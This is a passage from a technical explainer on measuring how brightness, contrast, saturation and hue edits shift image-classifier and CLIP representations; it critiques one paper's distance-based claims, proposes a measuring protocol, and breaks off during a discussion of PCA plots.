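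The edits can also be compared with a common training setting, Torchvision's random distortion, which copies the training recipe of an object detector called SSD. By default, it multiplies brightness by 0.875 to 1.125 and contrast and saturation by 0.5 to 1.5, and it shifts hue by at most 0.05 of the circle. The two milder contrast and saturation levels used by Wu and colleagues are within these ranges, and the two stronger ones are outside. Their mildest hue shift is twice the limit. Their first brightness level is near the edge of the range, since multiplying by 1.125 adds 16 to a value of 128. The comparison isn't perfect, because the distortion also shuffles the red, green and blue layers half the time, which can turn orange into blue.

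Their settings only increase brightness, contrast and saturation, so their results can't show how the networks respond to darker or paler pictures. The settings also shift hue in only one direction. A shift of 0.1 the other way would make the orange pixel crimson, (200, 40, 56), instead of yellow-green.

### Why "small" depends on the measure

Adding 16 levels to every value of a 224 by 224 image, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image by a Euclidean distance of

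√150,528 × 16/255 ≈ 24.3.

Monteiro and Loubes (2026) proved in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* that adding one constant to every pixel is the smallest change that gives an image a chosen average brightness. Any other way of raising the average by 16 levels would therefore change the image more.

This distance is far greater than adversarial attacks are usually allowed. In their own adversarial tests, Wu and colleagues limited the attack to changing each value by at most 8 levels, which caps the Euclidean distance at about 12. Many other ImageNet studies set a Euclidean limit of 3. The mildest brightness edit is eight times that limit, yet most people would regard it as a minor adjustment. The distance also depends on the units, and for the same edit it is about 6,200 in brightness levels and about 108 after normalisation.

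Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, explain why people tolerate such large changes. An ordinary attack changes each pixel separately, which adds noise, so the changes have to be small to go unnoticed. They instead apply one function to the colour of every pixel. Pixels that shared a colour before the edit still share one after it, so outlines and shading survive even if the colours change a lot. All four photometric edits have this form, although the contrast function also depends on the mean of the picture. They add that distance in red, green and blue is only weakly related to perceived difference, so they also measure changes in CIELUV, a set of colour coordinates in which equal distances look roughly equal.

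Their experiments show that uniform changes can harm a network's accuracy. They searched for a damaging colour function and reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-32, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to 3.0 per cent on CIFAR-10. However, this is a result about adversarial examples because it relied on a search, which a standard brightness edit does not involve.

Researchers can also drop the pixel limit and judge an edit by whether people still recognise the content. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models with changes of any size, including coloured geometric masks over the picture. To check that the masked content was still recognisable, they asked six people to sort masked photographs into ten classes. The people's accuracy stayed above 93 per cent even under the most opaque masks. This is the viewer test from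 the previous section, and it suits photometric edits better than any limit on pixel distance.

### The first layer

Much of an edit's path through a network such as ResNet-50 follows from the network's design and can be worked out without an experiment. The first layer of ResNet-50 has 64 filters, each of which computes a weighted sum over patches of 7 by 7 pixels in all three colours. If every input value rises by *c*, a filter's output rises by *c* times the sum of its weights. Added brightness does not affect a filter that detects edges, because its positive and negative weights cancel, but a filter that averages a patch passes the change on in full.

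The border of the picture is an exception because the network surrounds the image with zeros. An edge filter there covers both pixels and zeros. A uniform brightness edit raises only the pixels, so it creates a faint edge around the frame.

A contrast edit that stretches all values by a factor of 1.25 also multiplies the output of every edge filter by 1.25, but the output of a filter for the average level may hardly change. Three simplified filters, applied to a patch filled with the orange pixel, show how the edits differ.

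| Edit | Average level | Red minus green | Mean of red and green, minus blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 80 | 120 |
| Brightness +16 | 136 | 80 | 120 |
| Contrast 1.25 | 122 | 100 | 150 |
| Saturation 1.25 | 116 | 100 | 150 |
| Hue 0.1 | 141 | −16 | 152 |
| Hue 0.4 | 141 | −160 | −64 |

Contrast and saturation have the same effect on both colour filters here. They differ elsewhere in the picture, because contrast strengthens the edges between light and dark greys and saturation does not change them. Only the hue edits reverse the sign of a filter's output. A ReLU directly after the red-minus-green filter would turn its output of −16 into zero, while a filter with the opposite weights would now have a positive output.

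Measurements on AlexNet suggest that real networks contain filters much like these. *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* (2018) found that the colour-responsive units in AlexNet's first layer compute linear functions and respond broadly to two directions in colour space. The early layers process colour and lightness largely separately. In such a network, brightness and hue edits should therefore act mainly on different early units, although this is a deduction from the filters and not a result of the study.

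### Colour in the deeper layers

Several studies have looked for colour-sensitive units deeper in the network, mostly by removing colour and recording what changes. In *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk compared the average activation of each unit in VGG-19 for colour photographs and for greyscale copies. They classed about 7.1 per cent of the units in each layer as colour-sensitive. This percentage is a poor measure of how much the network relies on colour, because they set the threshold at two standard deviations of each layer's own scores. If the scores followed a bell curve around zero, nearly 5 per cent of units would pass that threshold in any layer. Averaging also hides units whose activation rises for some pictures and falls for others when colour is removed.

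In their second experiment, Engilberge and colleagues fed the network 100 plain images that differed only in hue, in steps of 0.01 of the hue circle. Most colour-sensitive units responded most strongly at one or two hues. One deep unit responded to yellow, and the photographs that activated it most were of yellow buses. The effect of a hue shift on such a unit depends on whether the shift moves a colour towards or away from a hue that activates the unit strongly.

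Equal hue steps may therefore have unequal effects. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* reports that a network trained on ImageNet can represent colours in categories, so a step across a category boundary may have a larger effect than an equal step within a category. Sensitivity to hue also depends on the architecture. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) reports that sensitivity varied almost linearly with hue in networks that passed their signals through a layer of one to four filters, but highly non-linearly in shallow networks with wider layers.

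The evidence is mixed on whether colour edits fade with depth, as they might if a network trained to name objects discards irrelevant properties. Engilberge and colleagues and the AlexNet study both found that average colour sensitivity fell in deeper layers. Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, found high colour sensitivity in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. They took the image patches that activated each unit most and varied the hue and colour strength of parts of those patches. The two results may be compatible, because a layer with low average sensitivity can still contain units that are highly sensitive to colour. Either way, a tester can't assume that a colour edit fades before it reaches the logits.

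In the late layers that Flachot and Gegenfurtner studied, the preferred hues lay mostly along an axis from blue to orange. The training pictures may explain this. *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures* (Sanchez-Cesteros, Rincon and colleagues, 2023) describes ImageNet-like photographs as biased towards greyish, orangish and bluish colours. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.965 between the distribution of hues in ImageNet and the hues to which units in CLIP's image encoder respond. The orange pixel therefore has a common colour to which many units are likely to respond, and the strongest hue shift moves it most of the way towards the blue end of the axis.

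Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues and Arias and colleagues both use an index that compares a unit's activation for its strongest image patches with its activation for greyscale copies:

colour selectivity = 1 − (total activation for the grey copies) / (total activation for the originals).

If the grey copies produce 60 per cent of the original activation, the index is 0.4. But removing colour is the opposite of Wu and colleagues' saturation edit, so a high index shows that a unit's activation depends on colour being present but doesn't show that the unit responds to stronger colour.

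Human colour vision is also an unreliable guide to which hue steps are small for a network. *The “super-importance of hue” in psychophysics, physiology, and AI* reports that several networks distinguish changes of hue and colour strength in a similar pattern to people, but *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) describes a study by Ehab and colleagues of more than 50 image encoders that found only weak agreement with human thresholds. The 2026 paper also notes that many studies of this kind use patches of flat colour, so they do not show how a network encodes colour in a photograph with shapes and textures.

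### From batch normalisation to the logits

ResNet-50 follows each set of filters with batch normalisation, which rescales every filter's output. During training, this step uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of pictures. In normal use, it uses averages stored from training:

output = *γ* × (input − stored mean) / stored standard deviation + *β*,

where *γ* and *β* are numbers that the network learned (real implementations also add a tiny constant to prevent division by zero).

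The stored averages describe the training pictures, so they no longer fit if every test picture is brighter. Suppose that a filter's weights add up to 1. Adding 16 levels raises the normalised input, and therefore the filter's output, by about 0.28. With a stored standard deviation of 0.7 and a *γ* of 1, the result after normalisation rises by 0.4. A result that was −0.1 before the edit becomes 0.3, so the following ReLU outputs 0.3 instead of zero. A network that recalculated the mean from a batch of equally brightened pictures would subtract the whole shift. Evaluation code should therefore use the stored averages consistently, or the measured effect of an edit will depend on which other pictures are in the batch.

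A change of contrast can pass through the layers as a change of scale. In a network of weighted sums and ReLUs without added constants, multiplying the input by 1.25 multiplies every later value by 1.25. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 become 3.75, 1.25 and 0, which is a move of 0.79. The probability of the first class rises from 84 to 90 per cent, but the label can't change. Real networks follow this pattern only roughly because they have added constants, including *β* and the stored means. The example still shows that an edit can move the logits without moving the picture closer to another class.

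Near the end, ResNet-50 averages each feature over 49 positions in the picture to produce the penultimate features. Increases at some positions and decreases at others largely cancel in this average. A photometric edit affects the whole picture, so it can push a feature in the same direction at many positions, and that change remains in the average. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the penultimate features, so a change in a feature changes each logit in proportion to that feature's weight.

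### Predicting the change from slopes

For a very small edit, one can estimate the change in the logits without following each layer. If *x* is the list of pixel values and Δ*x* the list of changes to them, then

*F*(*x* + Δ*x*) − *F*(*x*) ≈ *J* Δ*x*.

Here *F* gives the logits and *J*, the Jacobian, is a table of slopes with one row per class and one column per pixel value. A brightness edit changes every pixel value by the same amount *c*, so each logit changes by *c* times the sum of its row in *J*. The first section's comparison of an attack with a uniform edit uses this calculation.

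Wu and colleagues use a longer version of this formula, the second-order Taylor expansion, to argue for their training penalty:

*F*(*x* + Δ*x*) − *F*(*x*) = *J* Δ*x* + ½ Δ*x*ᵀ *H* Δ*x* + *R*,

where *H* contains the rates at which the slopes themselves change and *R* is whatever remains. (They omit the factor of ½, but nothing in their argument depends on it.) They reason that penalising the distance between the two sets of logits will keep the slopes small. The network should then rely less on individual pixels.

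This conclusion does not follow for photometric edits. Suppose that a logit has a slope of 1,000 for one pixel value, −1,000 for another and zero for the rest. The slopes add up to zero, so a small brightness edit leaves the logit unchanged and a penalty based on brightness is zero. Yet the logit depends heavily on two individual values. The penalty limits slopes only in the directions of the edits used in training. The argument is stronger for adversarial examples, because attacks are designed to follow the steepest slopes.

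The second-order term also contributes almost nothing in ResNet-50. When the network uses its stored averages, it consists of weighted sums, ReLUs and pooling steps, so its logits are made of flat pieces joined at creases. Within a piece the slopes are constant and *H* is zero. The estimate *J* Δ*x* is therefore exact until the edit switches a ReLU on or off or changes which value a pooling step selects. This can happen at millions of places in the network, so a visible edit will normally cross many creases, and all the resulting error is included in *R*.

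The estimate can be too small or too large. In model A from the first section, the score falls from 4 to −1 between a brightness of 0.50 and 0.55 and is flat elsewhere. At 0.45 the slope is zero, so the estimated change is zero for any increase in brightness, but an increase of 64 levels (0.25) lowers the score by 5. At 0.51 the slope is −100, so the estimated fall for the same increase is 25, but the true fall is 4. Under a hue shift, the pixel's path also bends. Continuing in its initial direction for 36 degrees would take the orange pixel to (200, 216, 40), but its path turns at pure yellow and ends at (184, 200, 40).

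Running the network at several intermediate settings, such as +1, +4, +16 and +64, tests whether the slope estimate holds. If it holds throughout and nothing clips, the distance between the logits will be four times as large at +64 as at +16, and the squared distance sixteen times as large. A sudden jump between two neighbouring settings would suggest a steep stretch like the one in model A, while a curve that levels off may only mean that the edit has started to clip.

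## Measuring how far an edit moves the representation

Wu and colleagues base their claim about ordinary photographs mainly on a comparison of distances. They ran a ResNet-50 on ImageNet validation photographs and used its 1,000 logits as the representation of each picture. Their Distance Score (DS) is the squared Euclidean distance between the logits of two pictures:

DS(*x*, *x*′) = ‖*F*(*x*′) − *F*(*x*)‖².

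To calculate it, one subtracts the two logits for each class, squares the differences and adds them up.

They edited each original once, changing its brightness, contrast, saturation or hue, chosen at random. They then looked for a different photograph of the same class whose DS from the original was lower than the edited copy's. They report that such photographs are "easy to find".

They do not say how often the search succeeded, so "easy to find" could describe 5 per cent of originals or 95 per cent. Nor do they say which edits produced the examples or how strong those edits were. The four severity levels described earlier belong to a later experiment with smaller networks trained on CIFAR-100, so they may not apply here. If they do, the edit could be anything from 16 levels of extra brightness to a hue shift of 144 degrees. The number of edits is also uncertain, because the caption of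 the example pictures mentions slight adjustments of all four properties.

### Why one nearer photograph proves little

With 50 validation photographs per class, each original can be compared with 49 others from its class. The search succeeds if any one of them is nearer to the original than the edited copy is, which makes it very easy to find support for the claim. If a share *p* of all photographs of the class are nearer to the original than the copy is, the chance that at least one of 49 random photographs is nearer is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴⁹.

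| Share of same-class photographs nearer than the copy | Chance of finding at least one among 49 |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 99 per cent |

If a copy is nearer to its original than 98 per cent of same-class photographs are, it is a close neighbour by any ordinary standard, yet a search of 49 such photographs would have a 63 per cent chance of finding a nearer one. Larger collections make success more likely. If only 0.1 per cent of same-class photographs are nearer than the copy, the chance is about 5 per cent with 49 photographs but 72 per cent with the roughly 1,280 per class in ImageNet's training set. Examples are even easier to find if any original can be chosen. Even if only one original in 1,000 had a same-class photograph nearer than its copy, the validation set of 50,000 images would supply 50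 examples.

The test can also penalise a good classifier, such as one that gives every unedited cat photograph logits of exactly (9, 0, 0). If brightening one photograph changes its logits to (9.1, 0, 0), all 49 other cats are nearer to the original than the brightened copy is, although the edit has hardly changed the output. This would not matter for naming animals, but it could for an image search that should return an edited copy of a picture before other pictures of cats.

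### Neighbour rank and its baselines

A better test uses all the comparison photographs. For each original, the tester sorts the edited copy and the 49 same-class photographs from nearest to farthest from the original. The copy's place in this order is its neighbour rank. If three photographs are nearer, the copy has rank 4, and the share of nearer photographs is 3/49, or about 6 per cent. This share does not grow with the size of the collection, unlike the chance of finding at least one nearer photograph.

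Two baselines help in interpreting the ranks. If an edit moved a picture as far as replacing it with a random photograph of the same class, the edited copy would be equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 50. Its average rank would be 25.5, and it would rank first for 2 per cent of originals. Saving the original as a high-quality JPEG gives a baseline for a very small edit, because the change is almost invisible.

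The copy can also be ranked among all 49,999 other validation photographs, which shows whether an edit moves a picture farther than some changes of class do. If the classifier separates the classes well, the brightened cat in the example above would rank behind the other 49 cats but ahead of every picture of another class. Its poor rank among cats would then reflect how tightly the classifier groups them, not a large effect of the edit.

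Ranks don't show how far an edit moves the representation, so they work best alongside a ratio. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) studies generated images that produce similar responses in a chosen unit of a network. It divides Euclidean distances by the average distance between ImageNet pictures of the same category, calculated from ten pictures in each of 1,000 categories. It also measures the average distance between pictures drawn from all categories. The same method would work for edits. If the two averages were 20 and 35, an edit that moved a picture by 5 would cover 25 per cent of the average distance within a category and 14 per cent of the average across all categories.

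### How the choice of distance can reverse the result

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives logits of (8, 2, 0) for an original photograph, (5, 1, 0) for its edited copy and (7, 4, 0) for another photograph of the same class. The copy's logits differ from the original's by 3, 1 and 0, so its DS is 9 + 1 = 10. The other photograph's logits differ from the original's by 1, 2 and 0, so its DS is 1 + 4 = 5, which makes it closer to the original than the edited copy is, as measured by DS.

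Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two lists of numbers:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

where *u* · *v* is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For the original and its copy it is 42 / (8.246 × 5.099), or 0.999, and for the original and the same-class photograph it is 64 / (8.246 × 8.062), or 0.963. By this measure, the copy is nearer.

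| Measure | Edited copy | Same-class photograph | Nearer to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS | 10 | 5 | the photograph |
| DS after subtracting each picture's average logit | 4.67 | 4.67 | neither |
| Cosine similarity of logits | 0.999 | 0.963 | the copy |
| Euclidean distance between probabilities | 0.027 | 0.064 | the copy |

The tie in the second row shows how much of a DS can be irrelevant to the output. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but DS includes that shift. The copy's average logit is 1.33 lower than the original's, and this shared shift accounts for 5.33 of its DS of 10. With 1,000 classes, raising every logit by 0.5 would produce a DS of 250 without changing any probability.

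DS also depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling all the logits in the example quadruples the two scores to 40 and 20. Their order stays the same, so scores within one network can still be compared, but comparisons between networks are unreliable. A network trained with a penalty on DS, for example, could lower its score by producing smaller logits. *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021), whose tests include changes of brightness and contrast, reports a related problem with Euclidean distance, which made the networks look less stable than they were because it is sensitive to the absolute size of the activations.

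Cosine similarity has the opposite weakness, because it ignores size. If an edit shrinks the logits from (8, 2, 0) to (0.8, 0.2, 0), their direction doesn't change, so the cosine similarity is 1, but the probability of the top class falls from 99.7 to 50.0 per cent.

The two measures can disagree only when the lists of numbers differ in length, in the geometric sense. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, use the fact that for vectors scaled to a length of 1,

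‖*u* − *v*‖² = 2 − 2 cos(*u*, *v*).

Many encoders scale their final representations, usually called embeddings, this way. Sorting neighbours by Euclidean distance or by cosine similarity then gives the same order.

### What a cosine similarity means without a baseline

A high cosine similarity may show only that all the representations point in roughly the same direction. The points (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but they lie in opposite directions from their average, (10, 0). *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) describes a result by Rudman and colleagues that average cosine similarity approaches 1 when the average of the data is far from zero, whatever the shape of the data. This matters for ResNet-50 because its penultimate features are averages of ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so even unrelated pictures cannot have a cosine similarity below zero.

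Published baselines for CLIP differ widely. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.3 between embeddings of the same type (image with image, or caption with caption) for MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. Subtracting the average embedding reduced this to zero. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023), which studies pictures generated with Stable Diffusion, reports values of 0.70 to 0.90.

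If *b* is the average similarity between pictures in a collection and *c* is the similarity between an original and its copy, subtracting the average embedding changes *c* to roughly

(*c* − *b*) / (1 − *b*),

provided that both pictures are typical of the collection. With a baseline of 0.3, a similarity of 0.72 becomes 0.60, which still indicates a close relationship. With a baseline of 0.7 it becomes 0.07, hardly more than for two random pictures.

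Even a baseline for the whole collection may not suit every picture. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) defines the conformity of an embedding as its average cosine similarity to all the others in a set, and finds that it varies between samples. A picture of a common scene may have so many close neighbours that a small movement lowers its edited copy many places in the ranking, while the edited copy of an unusual picture may keep rank 1 after a large movement. This is another reason to report both the rank and the distance.

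### Logits, penultimate features or probabilities

ResNet-50 computes its 1,000 logits from 2,048 penultimate features, so the features can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. The penultimate features are the right place to measure if people use the network for image search or plan to train a new classifier on top. For the existing classifier, measurements there may include a lot of movement that doesn't affect the output.

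Logits leave out that movement, but DS gives equal weight to likely and unlikely classes. If an edit lowers the top logit by 3 and shifts each of the other 999 by 0.1, the small shifts contribute 9.99 to DS and the large one 9. Most of the score would then come from classes to which the network had likely assigned almost no probability.

Probabilities correct this imbalance, but when the classifier is very confident they can barely change even if the logits change a lot. In the example with three classes, the top logit falls by 3 and the second by 1, yet the top class's probability only falls from 99.7 to 97.6 per cent. If the classifier were less certain, with logits of (2.5, 2, 0), the same change would cut the top class's probability from 59 to 14 per cent and change the label.

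The margin is the gap between the highest logit and the next highest. The edit in the example reduces it from 6 to 4. Reporting the margin along with the distance shows whether the picture has moved towards another label or in a direction that does not affect the answer.

### Measurements of photometric edits

Such measurements predate the claim by Wu and colleagues. *Discriminative Unsupervised Feature Learning with Exemplar Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) changed the contrast, colour and position of 500 images from the STL-10 dataset. It reports the distance, after normalisation, between the features of each original and its altered copy. It also reports classification accuracy at different strengths of change, because distance does not measure how informative the features are.

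In *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP*, Dahal, Murad and Rahimi (2025) applied nine image edits separately to 13,312 captioned pictures from the internet. They measured the cosine similarity and Euclidean distance between the CLIP embeddings of each original and its edited copy. Changing brightness and contrast with a limit of 0.2 moved the embeddings little. Colour jitter, with brightness, contrast, saturation and hue each set to 0.2, moved them more, and strong noise moved them most.

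The difference between the two photometric edits suggests that colour affects CLIP's representation more than moderate changes of brightness and contrast do. It can't show whether hue or saturation was responsible. If the hue setting has the usual unit, it was large, allowing rotations of up to 72 degrees. Dahal and colleagues chart the movements but give no distances to other pictures as a baseline. They also call the effect of perspective changes minimal in one part of the paper and drastic in another, so their ranking of the nine changes needs some caution.

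Liu and colleagues tested six encoders from the CLIP and DINOv2 families on nine kinds of change, including brightness and contrast but not hue or saturation. They applied each change to each picture at five evenly spaced settings and calculated the radius of the smallest ball containing all the resulting embeddings. A radius of 0 means the change has no effect, and 1 is the maximum. Transformer encoders had smaller radii than ResNets of similar size. DINOv2 had smaller radii than a CLIP encoder of the same architecture and size for brightness and contrast, but not for every kind of blur.

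They also measured how much the changes reduced accuracy. They used CLIP as a classifier by matching each picture to the closest class name, and trained a single extra layer to classify DINOv2 embeddings. The table gives the average drop in ImageNet accuracy in percentage points.

| Change | CLIP (68.4 per cent on originals) | DINOv2 (86.6 per cent on originals) |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 2.1 | 0.9 |
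| Contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Out-of-focus blur | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Blur as through frosted glass | 9.4 | 3.7 |

The losses from photometric edits are small, even though the edits were sizeable. Brightness settings ran from 0.1 to 0.5 of the full range, or about 26 to 128 levels, and the contrast edits left 30 to 70 per cent of the original contrast. Brightness edits caused larger losses on Food101, a dataset of food photographs, at 3.6 points for CLIP and 3.3 for DINOv2.

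Liu and colleagues call the encoders generally non-robust, but they don't report distances between different pictures to compare the radii with. Their stronger evidence is that changes with a larger average radius also reduce accuracy more, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.94. They found a similar pattern among individual pictures, although some of it may come from pictures that the classifier got wrong before any edit.

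In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) applied about 50 augmentation techniques to pictures from three datasets, used each altered picture as a search query and checked whether the result belonged to the right category. They also scored how realistic the altered pictures looked, because failures on unrealistic pictures may not occur in real use. Simulated weather was among the techniques that caused the most failures. They tested only one strength of each technique, so other strengths could change which techniques cause the most failures.

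The results of Dahal and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary changes of brightness and contrast move modern encoders' representations less than many other changes do. Neither group reports how often a same-class photograph was nearer to the original than the edited copy was, so their results don't test Wu and colleagues' comparison. Both groups also studied encoders, whereas Wu and colleagues used a ResNet-50 classifier.

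Hue needs separate treatment because it runs in a circle. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) changed the hue of rendered shapes in small steps and recorded the features of several trained networks. The features varied with hue in a simple pattern that different objects shared, though the pattern was less exact in real photographs. A full turn of 360 degrees restores the original picture, so the distance must eventually fall back to zero. A test that requires the output change to grow with the setting, like the condition in Huang and colleagues' definition of semantic continuity for explanation methods, can therefore apply to hue only over part of the circle. Such a test also doesn't limit the size of the change, so a network can pass it even if its output moves much too far.

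### Blur, noise and missing pixels

Larger movements appear in studies of corruption, which mix photometric edits with damage such as blur and noise or leave photometric edits out. In *Mint*, Bao, Deng and He (2025) measured the spread of CLIP image embeddings around their class averages, and the spread of those class averages around the overall average. On CIFAR-100 pictures with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels, both spreads shrank as the corruption grew stronger. Across all the settings, accuracy correlated at 0.98 with the spread between classes and at 0.86 with the spread within them.

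Their explanation starts from the fixed length of the embeddings. If every altered picture gains the same new component, less of the length remains for everything else, so all the pictures look more alike. In their simplified model with two classes, the two spreads are

between classes = *m* / *T* and within classes = (*q* + *s*²*n*) / *T*, with *T* = *m* + *q* + *s*²(*d* + *n*).

Here *s* is the severity, *m* is the strength of features that identify the class, *q* is the strength of irrelevant features such as the background, *d* is the strength of a change common to all pictures, and *n* is the strength of random noise.

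With *m* = *q* = 4 and no corruption, the spread between classes and the spread within them are both 0.5. A common change with *d* = 8 and *s* = 1 reduces both to 0.25, so the classes remain equally distinct relative to the spread within them. Noise with *n* = 8 and no common change also reduces the spread between classes to 0.25, but it raises the spread within them to 0.75, so the classes overlap more. If a uniform brightness edit acts mainly as a common change, it could move every picture's representation a long way but have little effect on the arrangement of the classes. The label could still change, because CLIP compares the pictures with class names whose representations do not move.

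The accuracy figures fit this distinction but do not prove it. At the highest severity on CIFAR-10, CLIP correctly labelled 81.4 per cent of brightened pictures, compared with 64.5 per cent after a severe loss of contrast and 35.5 per cent with Gaussian noise. Because the spread shrinks, a same-class yardstick based on edited pictures would change with the severity, so the tester should calculate it once, from unedited photographs.

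In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) traced the effects of image corruption from CLIP embeddings to predictions. A concept bottleneck model scores an image for a list of concepts that people can inspect, then chooses a label from those scores alone. The researchers tested three such models on ImageNet with ten kinds of corruption: motion blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression, fog and six kinds of missing or faulty pixels.

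At the highest severity, the average cosine similarity between original and corrupted embeddings was 0.72, but accuracy fell from 70–75 per cent to 27–35 per cent, and the highest-scoring concept changed in 82–91 per cent of pictures. None of the ten corruptions was a photometric edit. Fog came closest because it lowers contrast, but it also adds a pattern. For the model that takes its concepts from image fragments, similarity under the most severe fog was 0.75 and accuracy was 28 per cent.

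Zhang and colleagues find the main change in the concept scores and describe the direction of the embeddings as largely preserved, with high cosine similarity. Their comparison suggests, however, that most of the loss of accuracy was already present in the embeddings. At the middle severity, the accuracy of an ordinary linear classifier using the same embeddings fell by 23.0 points, from 79.7 to 56.7 per cent. The three concept models lost about as much, between 22.3 and 24.7 points.

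Accuracy can also be quite different for edits with the same similarity. For the model with image fragments, accuracy at a similarity of 0.75 was 28 per cent with severe fog, 30 per cent with moderate noise and 38 per cent with small patches hidden. The direction of a movement matters as well as its size, so a single cosine threshold cannot separate harmless changes from harmful ones.

The concept scores in this model show how a distance measure can miss an important change. The model produces 2,048 scores that add up to 1 and differ very little from each other. Even at the highest severity, the Euclidean change in these scores was under 0.1 per cent, but the top concept changed in 91 per cent of pictures. This happens because the next step divides each score by its usual spread, which magnifies tiny differences. In one picture of a cockatoo with randomly missing pixels, the leading concept's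 score fell by 0.00008, more than two and a half times its usual spread of 0.00003, and the model changed its label to "American egret". A tester should therefore measure the values that the next layer receives, after any such rescaling.

### A measuring protocol

The tester should choose the originals at random, for example one from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, before seeing any results. The tester should then make a separate copy of each original for every edit and severity, including intermediate settings, within the limits that human viewers have confirmed. Using the same originals throughout makes the edits comparable.

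The tester should next save the logits and penultimate features of all the copies and of the whole unedited validation set. To compare logits, the tester should subtract each picture's average logit and use Euclidean distance; to compare penultimate features, subtract the average features of the unedited set and use cosine similarity. Each copy gets a neighbour rank among the 49 same-class photographs and another among all 49,999 other photographs. The tester should also divide each Euclidean distance by the average same-class distance and by the average distance between classes, and record the change in margin.

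The results should give, separately for each edit and severity, the median movement, the movement in the worst tenth of pictures, and the share of copies that are nearer to their original than any other photograph of the same class. An invented result might read: "After an increase of 32 levels, the copy was nearer than all 49 same-class photographs for 70 per cent of 1,000 originals, and the median movement was 0.3 of the average same-class distance." The 70 per cent would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. A result in this form would include the frequency, edit and severity that Wu and colleagues left out.

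Two control edits can reveal mistakes in the procedure. A zero-strength edit should give a distance of zero, apart from rounding errors. If it does not, the program may be cropping pictures at random or using batch normalisation in training mode. The high-quality JPEG copy should nearly always have rank 1. If it often ranks much lower, the tester should check whether the comparison set contains near-duplicates or whether the network groups each class very tightly.

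Very small distances for every edit can mean that a network barely distinguishes between objects. *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* measures how similar a network's representations of different objects are, which it calls uniformity. Some networks in that study seemed fairly stable under changes mainly because they represented different objects in nearly the same way. Dividing the distance for each edit by the distance between classes exposes this problem.

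A published result deserves caution if it relies on selected pictures, pools edits of very different strength, compares the raw DS of different networks, or reports a cosine similarity without a baseline. So does a result that uses only one distance, because another might give a different answer. Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which the outcome of a continuity test depended on both the type of change and the distance, so someone could easily choose a combination that favours the result they want. The calculation with three classes shows that this can happen even with a single edited picture.

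## Plotting the shift with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

Wu and colleagues also plotted logits to show where a picture's edited copies lie among other photographs of its class. Each picture has 1,000 logits, too many to plot directly, so they projected them onto two dimensions. They made one plot with each of three common methods: principal component analysis (PCA), t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), and uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP).

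Wu and colleagues chose one ImageNet validation photograph at random and made four copies, changing only the brightness, contrast, saturation or hue in each. They plotted these five images with the other 49 photographs of the class, giving 54 points. They report that in all three plots the copies were not the closest points to the original, and conclude that deep models "generally lose the correspondence" between a picture and its edited copies.

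This is weak evidence for a general statement, even if the plots are accurate. If only 5 per cent of originals gave this result, a randomly chosen photograph would still give it one time in 20. As with the distance comparison in the previous section, "not the closest" could also mean that only one photograph was closer. More fundamentally, the conclusion is about distances between lists of 1,000 logits, but the evidence is distances in a plot. Wu and colleagues already had the logits, so they could have calculated the original's distances to the other 53 points directly.

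### PCA shows part of each distance

PCA finds the flat plane that captures as much of the spread of the points as possible, and drops every point straight onto it. The program subtracts the average logits *m* of all the pictures, then finds the direction in which the remaining values vary most. Among the directions at right angles to that one, it again takes the one with the most variation. A picture's position on the page is

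*y* = *W*ᵀ(*F*(*x*) − *m*),

where the two columns of *W* hold the two directions, each scaled to a length of 1.

Dropping points onto a plane can shorten the distance between them but never lengthen it. By Pythagoras's theorem,

(full distance)² = (distance on the page)² + (hidden distance)²,

where the hidden distance is the part at right angles to the page. If two points are 10 apart on a PCA plot, and the plot uses the same units as the logits, they are at least 10 apart in full. If they are 1 apart on the plot, their full distance could be anything from 1 upwards.

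The order of the neighbours can therefore change. Suppose a classifier has only three logits and eight pictures have the positions in this table, relative to their average position.

| Picture | Position | Distance from the original on the page | Full distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Edited copy | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Photograph B | (0, 0, 4) | 0 | 4 |
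| Photograph C | (0, 0, −4) | 0 | 4 |
| Photograph D | (0, 8, 0) | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph E | (0, −8, 0) | 8 | 8 |
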